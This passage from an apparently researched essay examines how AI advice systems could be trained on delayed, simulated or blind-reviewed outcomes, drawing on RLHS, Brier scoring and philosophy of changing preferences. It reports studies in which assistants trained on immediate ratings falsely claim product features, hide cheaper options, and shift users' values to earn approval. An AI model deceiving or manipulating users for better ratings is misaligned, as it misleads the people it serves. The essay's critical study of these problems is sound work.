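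Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and recommend running at least a few to check any early predictor. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nobody will have ten-year results from its advice before late 2032. Until then, a chatbot company can learn what predicts ten-year results only from people who got their advice elsewhere, and it would have to assume that the same early signs predict the same outcomes for its own users.

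## Simulated outcomes and reviews that ignore luck

A developer who can't wait ten years for results can use a language model to generate plausible ones. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows raters a possible result before they judge the advice. This mainly helps keep them from rewarding advice that gives false hope. Developers could instead hide every result, so that raters have to judge the advice on what the assistant could have known at the time rather than on good or bad luck.

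### How hindsight simulation works

In the shopping version of RLHS, the assistant can see the specifications of three televisions. A second language model plays a customer who needs 8K resolution and can't see them. She questions the assistant, then picks a television or buys nothing. The second model also acts as a *world model*, simulating what happens next, such as whether her new television has 8K resolution. It then compares two such visits to different shops and chooses the better service. Training uses these choices as preference data. In Liang and colleagues' standard RLHF baseline, the rater chooses before learning the result.

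They express the difference as two values. Both are averages of EU, the true utility a person can expect from a given state of the world s:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here z is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and θ is what she cares about. The probabilities b are her own beliefs about the world. The probabilities P come from the world model, whose information w excludes the conversation. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what she does next. In the foresight value only, it also affects how well her choice seems likely to turn out.

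Suppose there is a 20% chance that a television has the resolution a customer needs. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Reply | Her estimate afterwards | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It almost certainly has 8K | 90% | Buys it | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| It probably doesn't have 8K | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

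Training on foresight would favour the false reply. Raising her estimate to 99% would increase that reply's foresight value to 0.98 but leave its hindsight value at −0.6, so training on hindsight would not reward an assistant for raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues add that errors in the world model are acceptable, because the assistant can't influence the model and so has no incentive to distort it. But training can still exploit those errors. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 40%, buying would be worth −0.2 and the honest reply would still score higher. At 60%, buying would be worth +0.2, and training would favour the false reply because it persuades the customer to buy. The rater also still reads the conversation, so warmth and flattery can raise the rating in ways the formula doesn't include.

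### What the theory assumes

A simulation has to stop somewhere. The paper's appendix shows that if it runs for N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst a person's situation can be at any one moment, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The limit shrinks towards zero as the simulation gets longer, but it can shrink slowly. With yearly steps and a γ of 0.95, a ten-year simulation could in the worst case miss 60% of the largest possible difference between two assistants, and a thirty-year simulation could miss 21%. A single step may be enough for a television, but the client who is six years from retirement would need a simulation covering decades.

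The theory also assumes that the more total reward a history contains, the more likely the rater is to prefer it to another. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues assume that "the human can accurately estimate all rewards received so far" and that her preferences don't change. Someone whose memory of the early years has faded doesn't meet the first assumption. The rater is supposed to go by the rewards she received, including those that came from luck, so judging advice by its result isn't an error in this theory.

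### Ratings rose while usefulness fell

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, and each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and old by today's standards. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B usually served as the user, the world model and the rater. The training data included 10,000 comparisons from each setting.

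In all three settings, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while simulated hindsight raised true utility. These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO learns directly from stored comparisons, while PPO generates new replies during training and scores them with a reward model.

| Rater's information | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
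|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Conversation only | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated result | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Simulated result | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Result simulated by the assistant's own small model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The simulated customers gave almost perfect ratings, but their average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of them bought something that failed their requirement.

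A follow-up by the same team, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested Llama-3-8B before and after training on immediate satisfaction, using 3,600 shopping scenarios. In these, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. After training, the model claimed that the feature was present in 67.9% of cases where it was absent, up from 11.8%, and in 84.5% of cases where the information was missing, up from 20.9%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it had become less likely to report the facts, but not much more confused about them.

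A customer could therefore learn much less from a "yes". The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so about 73% of the model's positive claims before training concerned products known to have the feature. After training, 39% did, slightly above the 33% a customer would get by picking scenarios at random.

Hindsight training on shopping alone also helped a little on other tasks. On one set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after standard training. After hindsight training, its answers changed with users' stated preferences in 66.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after standard training. A model that still changes its answers this often could easily tell a frightened investor what she wants to hear.

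### The study with 200 people

In the study with human shoppers, 100 people used a Llama-3-8B model trained on immediate feedback and 100 used one trained on simulated hindsight.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
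| Share of buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company comparing the two assistants on immediate ratings would have seen a gap of 0.05 stars, which could easily be due to chance, and missed a large difference in usefulness. The study also suggests that honesty lowered the second assistant's immediate ratings only slightly. Those ratings were correlated with true utility, while the other assistant's showed no significant correlation.

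Liang and colleagues describe the second rating as "long-term" satisfaction, but the median participant finished the whole study in just under five minutes. Participants chose from set questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance for only ten shopping scenarios. Ten people reading the same misleading reply provide good evidence about that reply, but much less about how often the training method produces such replies. The paper's p-values, as low as 4 in a billion, come from comparing participants, so they may overstate how well the result would extend to other conversations.

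### What the shoppers didn't learn

People who bought nothing also gave a second rating, but they learned nothing new before giving it. If a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable $400 television, she never found out. The return rate can't capture her regret either, because she had nothing to return. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) measures regret against the option a person gave up. That method would include her, but the researchers would have to tell her about the television she missed.

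Because of the same gap, an assistant can learn to conceal alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770. The assistant trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 model met her requirement, and she bought it. Her true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but a rater who learned only that the racks were adjustable would have had no complaint. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals the facts about every option, and report that it aligned ratings with utility. A simulator could similarly reveal what the job that the accountant declined would have been like, if it could predict that well. However, people may then mark down good advice because a rejected option happened to do better, as Baron and Hershey's students did when a man had missed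 a larger prize.

None of the shoppers spent their own money. The researchers paid them $1.10 to take part and assigned them a requirement such as 8K resolution, so returning the item cost them nothing. People may also act on advice less when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advice as more convincing than human advice (5.01 against 3.45), but neither kind changed their behaviour in a task with real incentives. If simulated users follow persuasive advice more readily than real users do, the simulated results will include purchases, trades and resignations that real users would not have made.

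To check their simulated users, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops. The model's preference matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But a simulator that matches the majority three times in four would still match it on all ten pairs about 6% of the time, and a majority vote leaves out the minority who would have reacted differently. *OdysSim* (2026) reports a broader test, in which simulators play customers of shops and airlines and are compared with human annotations. Three existing simulators scored between 47 and 67 out of 100 overall. Customer service is also much easier to imitate than a decision about retirement.

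Both the simulated user and the simulated outcome have to be realistic. In the shopping experiment, the assistant's own small model was an adequate simulator, but it only had to judge whether a product met a stated requirement. Simulating the March decision would require an accurate estimate of how often markets recover. With the fund values from the earlier example, holding beats selling on average only if the chance of recovery is above 44%. If the true chance is 50% but the simulator uses 40%, training will favour selling, even if the assistant is honest about everything else.

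Developers don't need a simulator when they can compute the result. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains one model to advise another on scored tasks. The adviser suggests an approach, the other model attempts the task, and the adviser's reward depends on the resulting score. This avoids ratings, but few people who ask for advice have a goal that a program can score within minutes.

### One simulated outcome or a thousand

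Even with a perfect simulator, a rater who sees only one outcome may reward luck. Advice to sell would look foolish in the half of simulated markets that recovered and wise in the half that fell further. The shopping experiments hardly tested this problem, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on luck.

RLHS draws new outcomes throughout training, so good and bad luck partly cancel out across many ratings. But the option raters favor overall can still have the worse average outcome. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 50. It loses 14 on average, yet raters who see one result at a time will prefer it to doing nothing in 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons will score the investment higher, and more comparisons will make this error more likely. Star ratings can cause a similar error when the gaps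 between stars don't match the size of gains and losses, as in the earlier example of bold and safe advice.

Developers can avoid this by averaging the outcomes before anyone gives a rating. In the client's case, they could simulate many markets, test both selling and holding in each, and show the rater the average and range of results for each choice. If the true chance of recovery is 50%, holding is worth $4,000 more than selling on average, but a small batch of simulations may give a different result.

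| Simulated markets per rating | Chance that selling looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

Simulating a thousand markets takes little time, while comparable evidence from real markets would take decades to collect. But the simulations all share the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator puts the chance of recovery at 40%, a thousand runs would almost always make selling look better. The average also leaves out how much a loss would hurt this client, so the rater needs to see the range of outcomes and know when the client will need the money.

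A single simulation will usually miss a rare harm. If a symptom is serious in 2% of users, one simulation has a 2% chance of showing the illness, while a hundred have an 87% chance of showing it at least once. These odds hold only if the simulator generates rare events as often as they occur. A language model that always writes the most typical continuation would never simulate the illness.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, search for such harms. Their system generates a branching tree of events that might follow from a piece of advice, and labels each event by likelihood, severity and timescale (days, months or years). It then selects the most important events, identifies groups they would affect, and writes feedback from each group's point of view. The assistant uses this feedback to revise its answer, and developers can train it to prefer the revised version.

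The method improved results by more than 20% on a new set of 100 prompts whose harms aren't obvious. It won most comparisons on existing safety tests, though with GPT-4o-mini it won only 50–55% of comparisons on one test and lost 39–41%. These tests assessed replies that nobody had acted on. A tree of possible harms can show why selling and holding might each go wrong without showing which is better, so an adviser trained this way could become too cautious.

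Recorded events can replace some of the simulator's predictions. *ReLiveGym* (2026) runs agents (models that act on their own over time) through several weeks of replayed events. After each day, a memory records the agent's past commitments, how they turned out and statistics such as the number of false alarms. Bansal and colleagues similarly used archived starting points and exact replay to train a model for their simulated wholesale business. Replay can test two decisions against the same later events, so that neither benefits from easier conditions.

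But a recording shows only one of the ways events could have gone. One method in *ReLiveGym* runs three agents, follows whichever has the best record so far, and drops weaker ones on days 2 and 7. If the task were investing, this method could easily select an agent that was lucky enough to buy before prices rose.

### Reviews that hide the outcome

A reviewer who never learns the outcome can't reward luck. In the client's case, the reviewer would receive the March conversation, her circumstances and the information available that day. The reviewer could check whether the assistant asked when she needed the money, described the tax correctly, explained both possible outcomes and gave a recommendation that suited her goals. Similarly, later share prices had no effect on the scores the expert gave stocks for the role-playing investors.

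The review has to take place soon after the conversation. By November, every financial expert knows that the market recovered, and Fischhoff's students couldn't set aside an ending they had read. To review old advice, a company could remove dates and names, though a sharp fall and recovery would be easy to recognise. It could also use a language model whose training data ended before the advice was given, and so doesn't include what happened next.

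A competent review can be more informative than many outcomes. In the earlier example, one bad outcome raised the chance that a client had a bad assistant from 50% to only 55%. If a reviewer correctly identifies good and bad advice 80% of the time, a single negative review raises the chance that the advice was bad from 50% to 80%. To be equally sure from outcomes alone, the company would need about seven more bad outcomes than good ones, all independent. But if the reviewer is right only 55% of the time, one review is no more informative than one outcome.

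Reviewers can also share a mistaken belief. If financial experts all recommended a product with hidden risks, blind reviewers would reward an assistant for recommending it too, and only real outcomes would expose the error. A company could test the reviewers' criteria against outcomes for thousands of clients while still hiding each client's result from whoever judges the advice that client received.

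Training on the quality of a reply is already practical. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) rewards an advice model with the average of five quality ratings, with harm and unnecessary length lowering the score. It also finds that the model can challenge people constructively but rarely does so without guidance. A reviewer's checklist should therefore give credit for justified disagreement, or the assistant may learn to give clear, harmless replies that never question the user's plan.

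### Scoring an assistant's forecasts

Reviewers may not know whether a 50% chance of recovery was a reasonable estimate. Calibration scoring checks such estimates against what happened, while allowing for unlikely outcomes. An assistant is *calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

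penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term comes from luck and is the same for every forecast of that event. The forecast affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the true chance. If the market has a 50% chance of recovering, an assistant that says 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that says 80% to reassure the client averages 0.34.

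In a single case, the reassuring forecast may score better. If the market recovers, the reassuring forecast's penalty is 0.04 and the honest forecast's is 0.25. A company would need about 87 independent events like this one for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eighty-seven clients asking about the same crash would count as only one event. But an assistant can forecast many things that resolve quickly and independently, such as whether a cough will clear within two weeks or whether a job application will lead to an interview.

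Forecasts need to be informative as well as calibrated. If half of all coughs clear up within two weeks, an assistant that gives everyone a 50% chance is calibrated, but its forecast doesn't help users tell whether their own cough is likely to clear up. Its average Brier penalty is 0.25. An assistant that correctly sorts users into a group with a 90% chance and a group with a 10% chance is also calibrated, and its average penalty is 0.09. The Brier score therefore rewards useful distinctions between users as well as honesty.

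An assistant could also lower its penalty by making only easy forecasts, so the company should decide which questions it must answer. Forecasts have to be clear enough to score, which "you may well recover" is not. Forecasts about rejected options can't be scored either, such as how the accountant would have done at the company she turned down. And accurate forecasts don't guarantee good advice. An assistant might give the client accurate odds of a recovery and then recommend selling, although she won't need the money for twenty years.

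### Asking raters to imagine the next few months

An easier option is to change the question raters answer. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, collected 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. For each post, they compared two popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters were teachers, therapists, personal trainers and people in similar jobs, and didn't know who had written each reply. They ranked the four replies by overall effectiveness, then again while imagining that the person followed the advice "consistently over the next few months". The researchers told them to consider whether the advice was feasible, whether the person would stay motivated and whether the benefits would last.

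The AI replies ranked above the human ones on both questions, and the gap was wider on the long-term question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about equal for overall effectiveness. GPT-4o did better on the long-term question, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless write later that raters preferred GPT-4o.

In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of human and GPT-4o replies. A human reply that a language model had improved ranked first overall, while an improved GPT-4o reply ranked first for long-term benefit. The wording of the question may affect which reply a company trains its model to give. But the long-term question came second and asked raters to think again, which may have encouraged them to change their rankings. Length may also have mattered, since human replies edited by a language model alone averaged 317 words. Those edited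 with guidance from the first study's raters averaged 120 words and came last on both questions.

Kumar and colleagues didn't follow the people who had asked for advice, so nobody knows whether the long-term rankings predicted their progress better than the overall ones. A rater who imagines the next few months is still giving what Liang and colleagues call a foresight value, and a persuasive reply can still influence it. The instruction may help by reminding raters that people abandon ambitious plans. A company could test this by giving the instruction to half of its raters and checking which half better predicts real follow-up ratings like those Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected.

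A rater instructed to imagine the client with the falling fund following the advice until November would also have to imagine what the market does, and might picture a recovery or another crash. Showing every rater the same thousand simulated markets would at least stop the score from depending on which outcome the rater happened to imagine.

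## Which of a person's judgements should count

A rater who had seen a thousand simulated markets and allowed perfectly for luck could still disagree with her own judgement ten years later, because she might want different things by then. A company would have to decide which of her judgements to train on, and better measurement wouldn't settle that. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food, so whatever the assistant does will go against one of her requests.

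### Present choice and considered choice

One answer is to respect what Alice wants now. She is the one who will eat the meal, and an adult doesn't need permission to change her mind. Economists also argue that people's choices provide all the information anyone needs, because nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and rational people who want pleasure will choose whatever brings it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) rejects this argument, using the example of a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, and his choices reveal nothing about the pain.

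Alice's case is also difficult because both of her instructions were present choices when she gave them. An assistant that always follows the latest instruction would accept her ban on fast food and then drop it as soon as she objected, so the ban could never work as she intended.

Another answer is to follow the judgement Alice makes on reflection, away from temptation. Present bias supports this, since a craving can change her ranking without teaching her anything. The two-selves model of social media use also measures welfare by the reflective self alone. But an assistant can't easily tell whether Alice has lapsed or has learned something, such as that the diet makes her miserable or that her original diagnosis was wrong. People can also want their values to change. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a man who values seriousness in everything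 but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more.

### Life as lived and life as remembered

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish *experienced utility*, or how good or bad life feels at the time, from *remembered utility*, a person's later verdict on the whole episode. They define the total utility of an episode as

total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how good or bad moment t feels, with zero as neutral. Every moment counts equally, however long ago it was.

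In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Their memory of each trial was close to an average of its worst and last moments, and duration had little effect. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, the correlation between the length of the procedure and their later ratings of it was only .03.

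Delayed ratings of advice could favour options that involve more discomfort. Suppose an assistant can recommend four weeks of physiotherapy with discomfort at 6 out of 10, or the same four weeks followed by four unnecessary weeks at 2. The weekly scores add up to 32 for the longer course and 24 for the shorter one. But the average of the worst and last weeks is 4 for the longer course instead of 6, so patients may remember it as less unpleasant. This is an extrapolation, because Kahneman and colleagues studied short episodes in which people were passive.

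Counting every moment equally is also open to dispute. Mitrouchev (2023) argues in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* that philosophical problems may require economists to reconsider both this assumption and the assumption that each period can be valued separately. The formula gives a career that starts badly and ends well the same value as one with the same moments in reverse order. Kahneman and colleagues can answer that any pain caused by decline is already counted in the later moments, but this won't satisfy someone who cares about the shape of her life for its own sake.

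Kahneman and colleagues apply the theory only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant criterion. Someone who spends a year nursing a dying parent may have excellent reasons that don't depend on how pleasant the year is. In *Living, and thinking about it*, written later with Riis, Kahneman drops his earlier position that people's evaluations of their lives are merely flawed measures of experienced happiness. He and Riis argue that these evaluations matter in their own right because they guide decisions and because people care deeply about the story of their lives. They recommend measuring experienced happiness and life evaluations separately.

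### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a university, a single entity made up of different members over time. The self who exists now decides on behalf of all of them. For a choice whose results are certain, she should pick the option with the highest

value = Σ weight of each self × how much that self values the outcome

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so conservation suits her better. But studies suggest that police training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like police work. He illustrates the choice with these numbers.

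| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Aneri should join the police if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. This result depends heavily on the 18. If it were a 7, her future self would need more than 80% of the weight. The 18 is hard to reconcile with Pettigrew's description of the case, in which police work would suit her new values only "very slightly better" than conservation suits her present ones.

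Pettigrew objects that equal weights can favour learning to accept an oppressive society over making it less oppressive, if acceptance brings enough satisfaction. He therefore gives more weight to selves whose values are close to the present self's. He also gives more weight to selves that share the present self's memories and beliefs, and to earlier selves that made sacrifices for it.

A company would struggle to train an assistant on a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future judgements. It would need to put them all on a common scale, but a police officer's 7 may not mean the same thing as the 7 she gave as an applicant. The weights also depend partly on how much she cares about who she was and who she will become, so an assistant that set them for her would be making much of the decision itself.

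### Why later gladness may not justify a choice

People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) accepts this reasoning for a choice between working on a paper and seeing a film. But a 14-year-old could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now. She should wait, even though she would love the child and be glad the child exists.

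Harman denies that the young mother's gladness is a mistake. The mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to prefer the life in which that child exists, even if she recognises that waiting would have been better for her. Before conceiving, she had no child to love, so she didn't yet have that reason. Harman therefore rejects the principle that people should now prefer whatever they will reasonably prefer later, even in cases where their later judgement will be no worse informed.

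How glad a person is about a choice doesn't show whether it was wise. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad of it. If she didn't, she would feel only mildly satisfied at having been prudent. A company that compared delayed ratings of the two choices would find that the unwise one scored higher.

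Harman still thinks later gladness is usually good evidence, but she lists reasons to discount it: it may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from an attachment the choice created or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

She leaves open whether the argument also works in reverse for regret, by which she means wishing one had chosen otherwise. It would if a good choice could give someone a reasonable aversion to having made it, as motherhood gives a mother love for her child. Pettigrew describes a case close to this, in which a novelist knows that writing her book will raise her literary standards, so that she will look down on the book and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so her regret can't show which was wrong.

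Pettigrew goes further than Harman and argues that both gladness and regret involve the wrong comparison. Suppose a diner is choosing between two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream slightly more, and she gets the sorbet. She enjoys it but wishes she had the chocolate. The second comes with a pill that makes her hate both, but chocolate slightly less, and she gets the chocolate. She dislikes it but is glad it isn't the sorbet. She should obviously choose the first menu. On the Decision Regret Scale, patients rate whether they would make the same choice again, so the second menu would score better on that item. Asking people how well their lives are going avoids this problem but leaves the problem of comparing the scales they use to answer.

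### A patient who adapts and a career that changes its holder

Suppose a man with a badly injured leg asks an assistant whether to have it amputated or spend two years on operations that might save it. He expects to rate life with an artificial leg 3 out of 10. The assistant recommends amputation, and three years later he rates his life 7 and gives the advice five stars.

The man may have been wrong about what daily life would be like. Kahneman (2008), in *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, recalls that a decade earlier, researchers generally accepted that people adapt considerably to their circumstances, and that even moderately poor health seemed to make little difference to life satisfaction. If the man's forecast was wrong, his later judgement deserves more weight, and the assistant should have told him how patients like him usually fare. He may instead have stopped caring about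 the mountaineering he once lived for, or he may now be using 7 to mean "good, given his circumstances". In either case, the higher score doesn't show that his earlier judgement was mistaken.

He may also be unable to imagine himself as the man who kept his leg, which is one of Harman's reasons for discounting later gladness. She developed the argument partly for parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. Her objection to reasoning from later gladness doesn't depend on her controversial view that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Unlike the baby, the injured man already has goals that the decision could cut short. On Harman's argument, he can be right to value his present life without that settling what the next patient should do.

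An amputee's experience can help a patient who is deciding whether to have an amputation. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rationally rely on what parents say about it, and answers the objection that parents' gladness makes them unreliable. An assistant could apply this by reporting what amputees say about pain, work and friendships, and leaving out how many are glad they had the operation.

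Aneri's case is harder because better forecasts wouldn't remove the conflict. She could know exactly what police work involves and how it would change her, and still not want to become someone who likes it. If she joined and later gave the advice five stars, the rating would partly measure how well her police training had worked.

### When the adviser can change the judge

The formula for true utility that Liang and colleagues use contains a single θ for what a person cares about. Carroll and colleagues let θ change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They also include beliefs and emotions in it. A developer then has to choose whose θ to use:

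real-time reward = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

final reward = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ_end)

initial reward = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)

In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He scores being shown them at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's judgement at that step, so converting him over three steps gives −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, and the AI should do it. Final reward scores every step by his judgement at the end, so the AI should convert him even if there is only one step. Initial reward uses his judgement at the start, which gives −300, so the AI should leave him alone. But if he starts as a believer, the AI should keep him one under the same reward.

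Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It locks in her starting values, or leads her into a life she comes to hate |
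| Natural shifts | The people she might have become without the AI | It gives up on improving her values beyond that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if her values develop just as they would have without the AI | It forbids helpful change, and may allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | It still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and ignores later costs |
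| Privileged reward | One set of values that the developer considers correct | The developer may choose badly, and pursuing those values can still change hers |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every person she could become, each of whom must be no worse off than without the AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

Because of the fault in initial reward, freezing someone's goals isn't a safe default. A therapy chatbot that treated a client's first-day values as final would encourage any unhealthy patterns of thought the client endorsed that day. Even pursuing a person's original goals can change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI that used only his original values would push him to become a poet and to stay one even after he came to hate it.

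Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to optimizing both final reward, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them, and myopic reward, because nothing later counts. Replacing immediate ratings with delayed ones removes the myopia, but the rater is still someone the assistant has already influenced, and the assistant has had longer to do it. Alice's assistant could learn that soothing her worries about her health earns better ratings than encouraging her for months to eat well. She would be sincerely satisfied, and correcting her ratings for luck or hindsight bias would not reveal a problem.

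Longer delays help when influence eventually disappoints people, as clickbait does. But Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, real-time reward always favours changing a person if the change can make her more satisfied on average afterwards and the AI plans far enough ahead. Their deliberately simple examples show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. The examples also assume that the developer knows exactly what the person values and how that will change, so the failures are harder to dismiss as measurement error.

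### What an adviser could do, and the charge of paternalism

An assistant could state the conflict by telling Aneri that police work doesn't suit her present values, that training would probably change them, and that she has to decide whether she wants that. This lets her decide how much each set of values should count. But if users prefer firm recommendations, such an answer will earn lower immediate ratings, so developers would need blind reviewers to give credit for it.

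People could also set goals in advance, as Alice did. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who signs a document giving his future inheritance to the peasants who farm the land, and makes his wife promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. Parfit thinks she should keep the promise. Few people would want a chatbot to hold them to a diet so strictly. Alice could instead choose a waiting period before a change takes effect, a date for reviewing the goal, and exceptions such as new medical information. A company could then score the chatbot's replies against her goals with less risk of locking her into them.

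Limiting influence is harder, because people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. It also requires knowing how a user would have developed without the assistant. A company could estimate this for groups by giving some users access later than others, but not for one person. Restricting the assistant's methods is more practical than limiting its influence. For example, it could be allowed to change Alice's mind with accurate information but not with flattery or false reassurance.

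The objection to all of this is that it is paternalistic. If Alice asks for fast food and the assistant follows the judgement of some other version of her, it is treating her as a child. Her later gratitude is a weak defence, because the assistant may have caused it. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had objected that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

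One reply is that Alice asked for the restriction, though that doesn't apply to users who never set a goal. Another is that no option is neutral, since training on immediate ratings also favours a user's judgement at one moment over their later ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their developers intend it. This is a good reason to choose the training target deliberately, but it doesn't give the developer a right to choose it for everyone.

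The objection is weaker against correcting a user's expectations than against replacing her aims. An assistant that tells the injured man that most amputees cope better than he expects gives him a claim he can check and reject, but one that steers him towards amputation because he will learn to like the result takes the decision away from him. He could argue with an open refusal, but not with training that had affected which options the assistant mentioned. A company that trains on anything other than users' present wishes should therefore tell them what it uses instead and, where possible, let them change it.
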